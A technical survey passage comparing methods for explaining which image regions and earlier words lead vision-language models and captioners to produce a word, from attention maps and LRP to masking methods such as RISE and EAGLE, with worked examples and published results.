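| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 51.3 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.4 | 68.1 | 81.2 |

The later layers agree better with people. For the last column, Liu and colleagues used marked examples to find the best tenth of the layers, and replaced each isolated bright patch with the average of its neighbours.

The later layers also gave more attention to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image when the answer was wrong. In one of these errors, the model associated "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) likewise reports cases in which attention falls on the right region but the text gives the object a wrong attribute. In a caption, the map for "red" could be bright on a blue car and so appear to support the wrong word.

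Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. The attention weights don't fully support this conclusion. A weight shows that the model retrieved something from a region, but the region's vector may have been wrong or vague. When the researchers darkened the parts of the image that received little attention, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. But darkening changes the encoder's input, so it may have helped the models perceive the evidence in the first place. For four of the eight models, the attention maps came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, so those gains don't show what the four models themselves attended to.

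A sharp map isn't a sign of a correct answer either. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), neither the number of separate bright areas nor the spread of attention correlated with correctness over 3,090 items (0.001 and −0.012). The tests covered three fairly small models. A classifier trained on eleven features of the attention predicted whether an answer was correct with only 52–55% accuracy. A more elaborate one that used all 32 layers of a model did better, with an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance. The attention weights therefore contain some information about errors, but a viewer is unlikely to see it on a heat map.

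### Removing what the map marks

If a map is faithful, removing its brightest regions should change the answer more than removing random ones. Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The more these drops exceed what masking the same number of random patches would cause, the stronger the evidence that the maps are faithful.

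*AnswerMap* (2026) makes that comparison for the model Qwen3-VL-4B. It divides each image into 64 cells and turns the eight highest-scoring cells grey. The table shows how often this changed a correct answer. TextVQA questions are about text in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and their relations.

| Cells removed | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
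| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| AnswerMap's own method | 53.4% | 22.4% |

On TextVQA, removing the attended cells changed about twice as many answers as removing random cells. On GQA, it changed no more answers than random removal. Rollout did about as badly on both datasets. *AnswerMap* proposes a competing method, but that method's success shows that some small regions do matter to the answers and that attention mostly missed them. The attention maps still included the sinks, so maps without them might have done better.

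The result also varies between models. *AnswerMap* asked each model to point at a described object and checked whether the map was bright there. Attention from the best layer scored 0.380 for the 4-billion-parameter model, below the chance level of 0.5, but 0.634 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Other tests support using attention as an explanation. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a module for finding visual evidence. Masking the regions this module attended to lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) combines attention from all heads and layers to explain answers about charts, and reports that a deletion test confirms the maps' faithfulness. Attention can therefore identify what a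 model relies on, but an auditor needs to test this for the particular model, choice of heads and layers, and kind of image.

All of these deletion tests use questions, which usually specify what the model should look for. When a model writes a caption, it chooses which objects to mention, and the earlier words can keep a word probable even after the image region it describes is deleted. Good results on questions may therefore not carry over to captions.

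### The dispute over attention as explanation

The general argument against treating attention as an explanation began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that classified texts and answered questions about them. They found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients. They could also often find very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. They argued that if two very different sets of weights go with the same prediction, neither can be treated as the reason for it.

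In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input, whereas a real network has to produce all its weights from one set of learned parameters. They also pointed out that the test means little on tasks where attention isn't needed, and found that equal weights worked about as well as learned ones on some datasets. They were able, to some extent, to train whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention, but the original weights were more useful for guiding a simpler model. They concluded that attention can provide one possible explanation, even if it isn't the only one.

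Jain and Wallace's result means that a bright patch on a caption's attention map doesn't show that the word depended on that patch. This matters most for words that the text already makes likely. In the opening stop-sign example, the network still produced "stop" when all the attention moved to the sky. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with redirected attention suggests the same for recent models, although it measured accuracy on questions, not the probability of each word.

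Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply suggests first checking whether a captioner needs its attention mechanism at all. TopDown benefited from its mechanism, since replacing it with a plain average raised the share of captions that mentioned an absent object. That makes TopDown's maps worth examining, but it doesn't validate the map for any single word. An auditor with access to the network can test a word by holding the caption fixed and giving every region the same weight. In the stop-sign example, this lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.80 to 0.65, so the attention pattern made the word more likely but did not determine it.

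## Can a word be traced back through the network to pixels and earlier words?

An attention map doesn't show how much each image region changed a word's score. Several methods start from the score and work backwards through the network, dividing it among the image regions and, in some cases, the earlier words. This calculation always produces a result, but the result depends on the rules for splitting the score, which researchers have chosen quite differently.

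### Grad-CAM for a caption word

Grad-CAM, a method from image classification, combines the gradients of a word's score with the encoder's output. Sun and colleagues applied it to captioners with attention. For a chosen word, they compute the gradient *g*ᵢ of its score with respect to each region vector *a*ᵢ. They add up these gradients to get one weight for each number in the vector, and then apply the same weights to every region:

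*w* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + …

map value of region *i* = max(0, *w* · *a*ᵢ)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. For each earlier word, Sun and colleagues add up the gradients over the numbers in its embedding.

In the opening stop-sign example, the region vectors were (4, 0) for the bird, (0, 4) for the sign and (1, 1) for the sky, and the word vector for "stop" was (0, 1). If we hold the attention weights fixed, each region's gradient is its attention weight times (0, 1). The attention weights add up to 1, so the gradients add up to *w* = (0, 1). The map's values are therefore 0 for the bird, 4 for the sign and 1 for the sky.

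These values don't depend on how the decoder divided its attention. If the photograph contained a second stop sign with an attention weight of zero, Grad-CAM would make it as bright as the first. The map shows where the image has features that support the word, which isn't necessarily where the decoder got them.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides a network's output score among its inputs. Samek, Arras and colleagues introduce the idea in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* with a linear model, which multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. The relevance of an input is then *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Apart from any constant term, these values add up to the output, a property called conservation. Their signs show whether an input counts for or against the output, so in a classifier that detects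 urban scenes, cars should get positive relevance and trees negative. In the linear model, a plain gradient would give *w*ᵢ for every photograph, whether or not it contained a car.

A deep network isn't linear, so LRP splits the score one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Suppose a neuron *j* adds up its weighted inputs *w*ᵢⱼ*y*ᵢ and a constant to get *z*ⱼ, and has received relevance *R*ⱼ from the layer above. The epsilon rule gives input *i* the share

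*R*ⱼ × *w*ᵢⱼ*y*ᵢ / (*z*ⱼ + ε × sign(*z*ⱼ))

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. An input that feeds several neurons gets the sum of its shares.

For example, suppose the score for "fork" has only two inputs. The hidden state supplies a value of 2 with a weight of 1.5, and the context vector supplies a value of 1 with a weight of −1. The score is 3 − 1 = 2, which is also the relevance to be shared out. With ε = 0.01, the value that Sun and colleagues use, the shares are

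hidden state: 2 × 3 / 2.01 = 2.99

context vector: 2 × (−1) / 2.01 = −1.00

The hidden state raised the score for "fork", and the context vector lowered it. The hidden state also carries information about the image, so the tracing has to continue before we can tell whether "fork" came from the text.

The epsilon rule can produce extreme values when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 2 has two inputs that contribute 3 and −2.9, their shares of that relevance would be about 55 and −53. In the encoder's convolutional layers, Sun and colleagues instead use a rule that passes relevance only to inputs with positive contributions. This rule preserves the sign of the relevance, so the layers after the convolutions determine whether a patch counts for or against a word.

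### The route through a captioner

Sun and colleagues describe the full route for a captioner with two LSTMs and the visual sentinel from Lu and colleagues' model. The first LSTM receives the previous word and the averaged image vector, and its hidden state controls the attention. The second LSTM receives the context vector and the first one's hidden state. The last layer then adds the second LSTM's hidden state to the context vector and scores every word. To explain one word, LRP goes through these steps in reverse:

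1. Take the word's score before the softmax and divide it between the context vector and the second LSTM's hidden state.
2. Divide the hidden state's share among the context vector, the first LSTM's hidden state and the second LSTM's own previous state.
3. Divide everything that has reached the context vector among the image regions and the sentinel, according to how much each one added to the weighted average.
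4. Divide the shares of the sentinel and the first LSTM among the previous word, the averaged image vector and the states from one step earlier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier word, back to the start of the caption.
6. Add up what the image regions and the averaged image vector received at every step, and trace it through the encoder to the pixels.

The resulting heat map includes image information that entered the memory several words earlier, which the attention map for the current word leaves out. LRP scores the earlier words on the same scale, but it stops tracing when it reaches one. If "broccoli" gets positive relevance for "fork", LRP doesn't show which part of the photograph led to "broccoli". It therefore attributes the image's influence through earlier words to the words themselves, much as a test with a fixed caption does.

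In step 3, LRP treats the attention weights as fixed. The decoder computes them by comparing its hidden state with each region, but Sun and colleagues don't trace back through this computation because the weights mainly scale the region vectors. In the stop-sign example, the score of 3.75 for "stop" divides into 2.66 for the sign region, 0.09 for the sky, 0 for the bird and 1.00 for the hidden state. The words "on top of a red" may have caused the decoder to attend to the sign, but LRP gives them no share of the score for that. LRP can therefore show that the sign region raised the score, but not why the decoder attended to it.

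LRP also explains a word's score rather than why that word scored higher than others. The sign region adds 2.66 to the score for "stop" and 1.60 to the score for "car", so it contributes only 1.06 to the difference between them. To find out why the captioner chose "stop" over "car", an auditor could trace that difference.

### Removing relevant patches and words

Sun and colleagues compared LRP with attention, Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM on the captioner above and on a second one with eight attention heads. They ran the deletion tests on COCO images.

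The image test hides the 20 most relevant patches and lets the captioner write a new caption. Sun and colleagues ran it on 9,645 object words, filling the hidden 8×8 patches with the average colour of the training data. They used only the captioner with the sentinel, because explaining eight heads separately would have taken too much computation. The target word disappeared most often when the patches came from LRP, Guided Backprop or Guided Grad-CAM, which all produce more detailed maps than attention and Grad-CAM.

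Guided Backprop's success makes this result harder to interpret, because the method had failed Adebayo and colleagues' check with random weights. Guided Backprop seems to mark mostly edges, so doing well on this test may partly reflect how much damage covering the edges of objects does. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the failed check and argue for judging methods by several criteria.

The word test deleted the three earlier words most relevant to a target word. It used only target words after the sixth position, so that there was enough text to delete from. For example, to explain "field" in "A red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field", LRP might select "sitting", "in" and "a". The test covered 3,710 object words and 11,686 function words for the first captioner, and similar numbers for the second. Deleting the words selected by LRP or the gradient methods lowered the target word's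 probability more often, and by more, than deleting random words did. LRP had the largest effect.

This is good evidence that LRP finds words that matter, but some of the effect may come from broken grammar. Deleting the words just before the target probably disrupts a sentence more than deleting words from its beginning. If LRP tends to select recent words, a fairer comparison would be to delete the last three words every time.

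### Relevance inside object boxes

Sun and colleagues also measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the named object's bounding box, for about 4,700 correctly predicted words per captioner. The detailed methods matched or beat attention, except in the captioner with eight attention heads, where attention did very well.

However, they scored that captioner by making a separate map for each of its eight heads and keeping the one with the largest share inside the box. The best of eight maps will tend to score higher than a single map even if the heads are no better. The result shows that at least one head often locates the object, but choosing that head requires a box around the object, which an auditor checking whether "bench" refers to anything in the photograph doesn't have.

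The signs of LRP's scores were informative. Little of the negative relevance fell inside the boxes, as expected if negative pixels count against the word. Guided Grad-CAM's positive and negative values both concentrated on the object, so its negative values can't be read as evidence against the word.

### Real and invented objects

Most of the LRP maps that Sun and colleagues show for invented objects contain many negative scores. The researchers take this as a sign that the captioner relied on the text for these words. But for a photograph of a man with a yellow frisbee, the captioner wrote "A man holding a banana in his hand", and the frisbee had positive scores. This error looks like misrecognition rather than the effect of a language prior. A signed map may therefore help an auditor distinguish these two causes of a wrong word.

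Sun and colleagues tested whether this works in general on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs with less training data than COCO. They collected 1,742 uses of the 20 most frequent object words in generated captions, of which 1,027 were correct and 715 were invented. They reduced each heat map to a single number and calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real object gets a higher number than a randomly chosen invented one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

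| Source of the number | AUC using the 5% quantile | AUC using the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.602 | 0.517 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Attention | 0.560 | 0.517 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.462 | 0.558 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.439 | 0.574 |

The 5% quantile is the value that 5% of a map's scores fall below. For LRP, it reflects how strongly the pixels with the most negative scores count against the word.

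The captioner's own gate did as well as LRP. The value 1 − β, the share of the context vector that comes from the image rather than the sentinel, had an AUC of 0.601, compared with 0.602 for LRP. With this many words, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.014, so the difference is well within sampling error. The captioner already computes the gate for every word, while LRP needs a full backward pass. LRP's figure is also biased slightly upward because it is the best of four statistics tried on the same words. An AUC of 0.60 is too low for flagging invented objects, because it means ranking a real and an invented object in the wrong order 40% of the time.

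### Training with relevance scores

Sun and colleagues then used LRP to retrain captioners. For each content word, they calculated the relevance of every number in the context vector and the hidden state, scaled these values to between −1 and 1, and added 1. Multiplying the original numbers by these weights strengthened those that supported the word and weakened those that opposed it. The last layer made a new prediction from the reweighted numbers, and they used this prediction in training, alone or together with the ordinary one.

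The table compares one round of this training with one round of ordinary training. It shows the gain in average precision for frequent object words, in percentage points. Higher precision means fewer invented objects.

| Attention | Image features | Flickr30K, self-critical | Flickr30K, cross-entropy | COCO, self-critical | COCO, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with sentinel | grid | +1.52 | +2.27 | +1.56 | +0.35 |
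| with sentinel | object regions | +0.77 | +4.31 | +1.98 | +0.74 |
| eight heads | grid | +1.73 | +3.73 | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| eight heads | object regions | +0.52 | +2.02 | −0.39 | +0.14 |

Every captioner improved on Flickr30K, but the multi-head captioners hardly changed on COCO. Sun and colleagues suggest that COCO's larger and more balanced data leave less bias to correct, and that the multi-head captioners already locate objects better. CIDEr scores mostly stayed close to the baseline, but the two captioners with a sentinel each lost about four points when trained on COCO with cross-entropy.

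The gains don't validate the heat maps, because this training uses relevance only in the last layer. That layer adds up its inputs, so dividing the score among them is straightforward. The training doesn't trace relevance back through the LSTMs, the attention or the encoder, where the division is more doubtful.

### Scoring image tokens against a word

Vision-language models have no separate context vector to trace. Token Activation Map, or TAM, the method from Li and colleagues, avoids tracing altogether. At the end of the network, every token has a vector *f*, and every word in the vocabulary has an output vector *w*. The model normally multiplies the two only at the position where it is about to write a word. TAM also does so at every image token *j*, to get a raw map for the word *t*:

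*A*ₜ(*j*) = max(0, *f*ⱼ · *w*ₜ)

These raw maps overlap. When Li and colleagues explained "fork" in a caption that had already mentioned a plate, much of the plate was bright as well. They regard this as interference from the earlier word and subtract it. Every earlier token *k* in the request and the caption has a raw map *A*ₖ of its own and a relevance *r*ₖ = max(0, *f*ₖ · *w*ₜ) to the new word. The estimated interference is the weighted average of the earlier maps:

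*E*(*j*) = Σₖ *r*ₖ*A*ₖ(*j*) / Σₖ *r*ₖ

If an earlier token is identical to the one being explained, its relevance is set to zero so that the word isn't subtracted from itself. TAM multiplies *E* by the number *s* that brings it as close as possible to *A*ₜ, measured by squared differences. This works out as *s* = Σⱼ *A*ₜ(*j*)*E*(*j*) / Σⱼ *E*(*j*)². The final map is

max(0, filter(*A*ₜ − *sE*))

The filter removes isolated bright spots. It sorts the nine values in each 3 by 3 window and averages them, giving the most weight to those near the median.

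Suppose an image has three tokens and "plate" is the only related earlier word. Ignoring the filter, *s* is 24/27 = 0.89.

| Image token | Raw map for "fork" | Map for "plate" | "Fork" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| plate | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| fork | 3 | 1 | 2.11 |
| table | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

The plate disappears from the map, and the fork stands out.

On COCO captions by Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM raised the overlap between noun maps and object outlines from 21.2% to 27.4%. A second measure, which is higher when maps for function words are dark, rose from 51.9% to 68.4%. Li and colleagues combine the two in an F1 score, which rose from 30.1 to 39.1. Across seven models, this score rose by 5.5 to 11.0 points on COCO. TAM needs no gradients or extra runs of the model.

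Used alone, the filter raised the overlap for nouns by 3.6 points, while the subtraction raised it by 1.2. The subtraction mainly darkened the maps for function words.

### What the subtraction can erase

Now suppose the photograph shows a plate and no fork, but the model writes "fork". The raw map might have 4 on the plate and 1 on each of the other two tokens. After subtraction, the plate has 0 and the others each have 0.19. If the model wrote "fork" because it detected a plate, TAM has removed the only sign of this and left an almost empty map.

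Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *DEX-AR*. They describe the subtraction and smoothing as heuristics that may not reflect how the model decides. They also point out that image tokens come before the caption, so the tokens' vectors don't change as the model writes. In "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat", the raw map for "cat" is therefore the same both times, although the word refers to different animals.

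This also casts doubt on the idea of interference. The raw map for "fork" would be the same if the caption had never mentioned a plate, so the earlier word can't have caused the brightness on the plate. More likely, the image tokens there contain something associated with both words. Li and colleagues show that related words have similar maps, with a correlation of −0.36 between how related two words are and the distance between their maps, but we would also expect this if the words shared real evidence.

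A more basic problem is that the model doesn't use the image tokens' final vectors to write the caption. In a transformer, a caption token draws on the image tokens' vectors from earlier layers. TAM can show which parts of the image the network associates with "fork", which is useful for locating objects, but not which parts made the model write the word.

### Gradients of attention

DEX-AR, a method by Bousselham and colleagues, analyzes each word at the step when the model generates it. In every layer, it applies the model's output layer to the current token's vector, as if the network ended there, to get a provisional score for the word the model eventually produces. It then computes the gradient of this score with respect to each attention weight in that layer.

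This helps in the earlier example of the word "bird", where the sky had twice the bird's attention weight. The gradients are 0.1 for the sky and 2.0 for the bird, so the bird is now far brighter. Attention sinks that have little effect on the word also fade, because their gradients are small, as several of Bousselham and colleagues' examples show.

DEX-AR doesn't multiply the gradient by the attention weight, so a region with a large gradient and an attention weight near zero will be bright on its map, although the model used almost no information from it. The map shows where more attention would raise the score, which can differ from the regions that contributed to the score.

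To leave out heads that mostly process text, DEX-AR gives each head the weight

max(0, largest gradient on an image token − largest gradient on a text token)

and adds up the weighted maps over all heads and layers. A similar comparison gives each word a weight, which DEX-AR uses to combine the maps of all the words into one map for the whole response. In one caption, the model wrote "suitcase" as two tokens. The map for "suit" marked the suitcases, and the map for "case" was almost empty because "suit" had already made "case" predictable. A nearly empty map for a noun could therefore warn an auditor that the model took the word from the text, but Bousselham and colleagues didn't test this on invented objects.

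In their deletion test, they hold the correct answer fixed and remove up to 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring. They measure perplexity, which rises as the model gives the answer less probability, and divide it by its value for the intact image. If removing pixels had no effect, this ratio would stay at 1 and the area under its curve would be 0.9. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5. ImageNet contains photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and VQAv2 contains questions about photographs.

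| Method | Area, ImageNet | Area, VQAv2 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.17 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.43 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Attention × gradient | 1.94 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| RISE | 1.24 | 0.92 | 11.8 |
| TAM | 1.82 | – | – |
| DEX-AR | 2.31 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

On ImageNet, DEX-AR does best, though plain attention comes close. With BakLLaVA, a similar model, the lead is much clearer, at 18.1 against 13.5 for the next best method. On VQAv2, all the areas are near 0.9. Removing the pixels each method marked as important barely affected the answers, so this test is weak evidence about which map is better. DEX-AR also takes about a sixteenth as long as RISE, which runs the model on many masked copies of the image.

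DEX-AR's maps overlapped better with object outlines than those of older methods, scoring 36.3% on PASCAL VOC photographs with LLaVA-1.5, against 28.9% for Grad-CAM. The researchers used the outlines to pick the best brightness threshold for each map, which inflates every method's score. The exception was PaliGemma, where DEX-AR scored lower than Grad-CAM on another measure, the share of a map's total brightness that falls on the objects (20.4% against 27.0%).

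Some of the maps did not highlight the object at all. The map for a train was brightest on the tracks, and the maps for boats highlighted sky and water. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that the models learned to rely on these surroundings. This is plausible, but the maps could also be wrong. Hiding the tracks and checking whether "train" becomes less probable would help distinguish these explanations.

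DEX-AR is designed to map only the information that the current token takes directly from the image. The map leaves out image information that reaches the current token through earlier tokens.

### Following influence through the text

Yuan and colleagues designed their method, VTRACE, to include those indirect routes. It starts with a table *W* of direct contributions between every pair of tokens. In each layer, attention changes a token's vector by adding something from each earlier token. VTRACE first subtracts the average addition of all image tokens from each image token's addition, and does the same for text tokens, to isolate what is specific to each token. It then measures how far each adjusted addition points in the same direction as the total change, keeps only positive values and averages them over the layers.

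An image patch can contribute to a word directly, through one token in between, or through several. After dividing *W* by its largest entry, VTRACE adds up all these routes:

*R* = γ*W* + γ²*W*² + γ³*W*³ + …

*W*² contains the routes with one token in between, *W*³ those with two, and so on. The number γ sets the weight given to longer routes. Because tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, the sum ends after finitely many terms, and VTRACE can compute it exactly as (*I* − γ*W*)⁻¹ − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

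Suppose a model writes "snowboard" after "snowy". The direct contributions are 1.0 from the slope to "snowy", 0.6 from "snowy" to "snowboard", 0.1 from the slope to "snowboard" and 0.3 from the board to "snowboard". With γ = 1, the slope scores 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.7 and the board scores 0.3. With γ = 0.2, the slope scores 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.044 and the board scores 0.06. In this example, the choice of γ determines whether the slope or the board is identified as the main evidence.

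A token's final score also includes routes that pass through it, because VTRACE multiplies the token's outgoing total by one plus its incoming total. This may favour image patches late in the sequence, because they have more patches before them to receive from.

Yuan and colleagues found that words in the request tended to outrank image patches, even when the answer depended on the image. They correct for this by masking all the image tokens, then all the request tokens, then both, and measuring how much the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the falls are 6, 2 and 10, the image's share is

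½ × (6 + 10 − 2) = 7

and the request's share is ½ × (2 + 10 − 6) = 3. VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that the image accounts for 70% of the total. The ranking of the patches among themselves stays the same.

Researchers tested VTRACE on Qwen3-VL-8B with six sets of visual reasoning questions, which the model answers after writing out its reasoning. The full method's image rankings had an insertion area of 0.631 (higher is better) and a deletion area of 0.327 (lower is better). Removing the indirect routes worsened these to 0.578 and 0.362, more than removing any other single part did. VTRACE also beat the older methods when the model's answer was wrong, with a deletion area of 0.398 against 0.424 for the best older method.

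AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, was often among the best of the older methods in this comparison. On one of the six collections, its insertion area was 0.563, compared with 0.600 for VTRACE. But when Li and colleagues tested AttnLRP on captions, its maps overlapped with object outlines by only 9.9%, less than half as much as the raw maps that TAM starts from. The two tests used different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the fact that a map can be faithful without being plausible.

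Like Sun and colleagues' version of LRP, VTRACE takes the attention weights as given. It also leaves out the layers between the attention steps, and it can't show evidence against a word because it discards negative contributions. Its scores are products of measured similarities, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that hiding the slope would lower the probability of "snowboard" by any particular amount.

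The method takes little compute, though. Attributing one part of a response took 0.24 seconds, and attributing every generated token took 0.26, because all tokens share the same table of direct contributions. At about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 gigabytes of memory, while AttnLRP used 87. Yuan and colleagues didn't test it on captions, and their tests scored whole responses, but the method can also take a single word as its target. An auditor could use it to list the likely routes to a suspicious word in a long caption, then test the strongest ones by hiding the patch or deleting the words in between.

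## What does hiding parts of the image reveal?

An auditor can hide part of a photograph, run the captioner again and see whether a word becomes less probable. Unlike the tracing methods, this needs no rules for dividing a score among inputs and no access to the network's inner layers. If the earlier words stay fixed, each run measures how the visible parts of the image directly affect the word. But a photograph cut into 64 regions has about 18 billion billion combinations of visible and hidden regions, so a method can try only a small fraction.

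### Random masks

RISE, the method from Petsiuk and colleagues, chooses combinations at random. To make a mask, it sets each cell of a 7 by 7 grid to visible or hidden with equal probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with smooth edges, and shifts it by a random distance. The captioner then scores the word on each masked image. A pixel's importance is the word's average probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible, estimated as

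importance(pixel) = 1/(*N* × E[*M*]) × Σᵢ p(word | image under mask *M*ᵢ, earlier words) × *M*ᵢ(pixel)

Here *N* is the number of masks, *M*ᵢ(pixel) is 1 if mask *i* leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, and E[*M*] is the average share of the image that stays visible.

Suppose a photograph has three regions and the captioner has written "a man riding a". The probabilities of "snowboard" are invented.

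| Mask | Visible regions | Probability of "snowboard" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | slope, rider, board | 0.80 |
| 2 | slope | 0.60 |
| 3 | rider | 0.10 |
| 4 | board | 0.30 |

Each region is visible under two of the four masks. The slope's score is (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70, the board's is 0.55 and the rider's is 0.45. The average over all four masks is also 0.45, so the rider makes no difference in this sample, even though its score is well above zero. RISE's scores are therefore informative only relative to the average. If the text alone makes a word almost certain, every pixel gets nearly the same high score, and a program that stretches the colours to fill the whole scale could turn random differences into a convincing pattern.

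Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 or 8,000 masks per map, depending on the network, and some maps were still noisy. Their evidence on captions is a single photograph, captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", with maps for "horse", "carriage" and "white". The caption doesn't contain "white", but the formula works for any word, so an auditor can check which regions would have supported a word the captioner didn't write. One run with a fixed caption gives the probabilities of all its words, so a single set of masks can explain the whole caption.

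### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a caption word, the players are image regions. A region's Shapley value is how much revealing it raises the word's probability, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the regions.

For the snowboard photograph, this requires four more probabilities. Suppose they are 0.05 with nothing visible, 0.65 with the slope and rider, 0.75 with the slope and board, and 0.35 with the rider and board. The slope raises the probability by 0.55 when it comes first or just after the rider, and by 0.45 when it comes just after the board or last. It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its value is

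(2 × 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.45 + 2 × 0.45) / 6 = 0.50

The board gets 0.20 and the rider 0.05. The three values add up to 0.75, the difference between showing the full image and showing nothing. Yuan and colleagues use the same calculation with two players, the image and the request, to decide how much of a response to credit to each.

Exact values require running the model once for every combination of regions, or 4,096 times for 12 regions. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a few regions designed to be more informative than squares on a grid. The method finds a small number of patterns that together approximate the encoder's output. The area where a pattern is strong becomes a region, and one extra region covers the rest of the image. In a photograph of someone drinking, three regions roughly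 matched the face, the glass and the shirt, while others followed the edges and corners of the picture.

They also changed what the regions explain. The model writes a new caption for each masked image, a text encoder turns the original and new captions into vectors, and the cosine between the vectors measures how much the meaning has changed. Because the model writes a new caption each time, the score includes the image's influence through earlier words. But the method gives one map for the whole caption, so it can't show which regions led to the word "fork". It could also miss a change to one noun if the text encoder gives both captions similar vectors. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) describes a similar method, tried on GPT-4o, that masks whole objects.

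Cafagna and colleagues asked 14 researchers in AI-related fields to rate explanations for 40 images. The model had answered a question about each image rather than captioned it. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (total agreement) to 5 (total disagreement), so lower numbers are better.

| Statement | Grid squares | Regions from the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| The marked areas are detailed enough | 2.46 | 2.18 |
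| The marked areas cover everything relevant | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| I feel I understand how the system decides | 2.51 | 2.32 |

Participants rated the regions from the encoder higher for detail and satisfaction but not for completeness. The differences were small compared with the spread of the ratings (standard deviations were about 1.4), and the participants agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's α was 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings also measure how plausible the explanations seemed to people, not how faithful they were to the network.

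### How EAGLE ranks regions

EAGLE, the method from Chen and colleagues, returns to single words and fixed captions. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and looks for a small set of them that accounts for a word. Every set *S* gets two scores:

insight(*S*) = p(word | only *S* visible, request, earlier words)

necessity(*S*) = 1 − p(word | everything except *S* visible, request, earlier words)

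EAGLE gives image regions two scores: insight, which is high if the regions are enough to produce a word, and necessity, which is high if the word becomes improbable without them. It then adds the two scores. To explain a phrase or a whole caption, it also adds up the scores of the tokens.

Finding the best set exactly would require trying every combination, so EAGLE uses a greedy search. It starts with the region that scores highest on its own, then repeatedly adds whichever region raises the score most, until it has ranked them all. In the snowboard example, the slope scores 0.60 + (1 − 0.35) = 1.25, the board 0.65 and the rider 0.35, so the slope comes first. Adding the board brings the score to 1.65, while adding the rider would bring it only to 1.35, so the board comes second.

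This search lacks the mathematical guarantee that greedy search has when a score is submodular. A score is submodular if a region never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores of EAGLE's kind can't be submodular unless every region always adds the same amount. In the snowboard example, the empty set scores 0.05 + (1 − 0.80) = 0.25, and the slope adds 1.00 when it comes first. It also adds 1.00 when it comes last, taking the score from 0.75 to 1.75. Every region adds the same amount first as it does last, so if its gains never grow as the set grows, they can't shrink either. The search may still work well without the guarantee.

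### Separating image evidence from language priors

Chen and colleagues also measure how much a word depends on the image. They argue that comparing the word's probability with and without the image can mislead, because the probability may rise and then fall as more of the image appears. To compute their influence score, they instead record the word's probability as regions appear in EAGLE's order, subtract the lowest probability from each value, and add up the differences. A high total is supposed to indicate that the word relies on image evidence, and a low total that it relies on a language prior.

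The algorithm in the paper's supplement instead subtracts each value from the highest probability. The two versions can rank words in opposite orders, as these invented examples with four regions show.

| Probability of the word as regions appear | Sum above the lowest | Sum below the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

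The third row shows another problem. Both versions start after the first region has appeared, so they leave out the blank image. A word that is already probable without any image scores zero, and so does a word whose probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.8 as soon as one decisive region appears. Including the blank image would tell these two apart. An auditor should look at the whole curve rather than the single number.

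### What the search costs

With 64 regions, EAGLE tries 64 candidates in the first step, 63 in the second and so on, for a total of 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080. Chen and colleagues count one model run per candidate, but each candidate needs two masked images, one for insight and one for necessity, so about twice as many images go through the model. Each word also needs its own search, because the best region at each step depends on the word. RISE uses more masks but can reuse them for every word.

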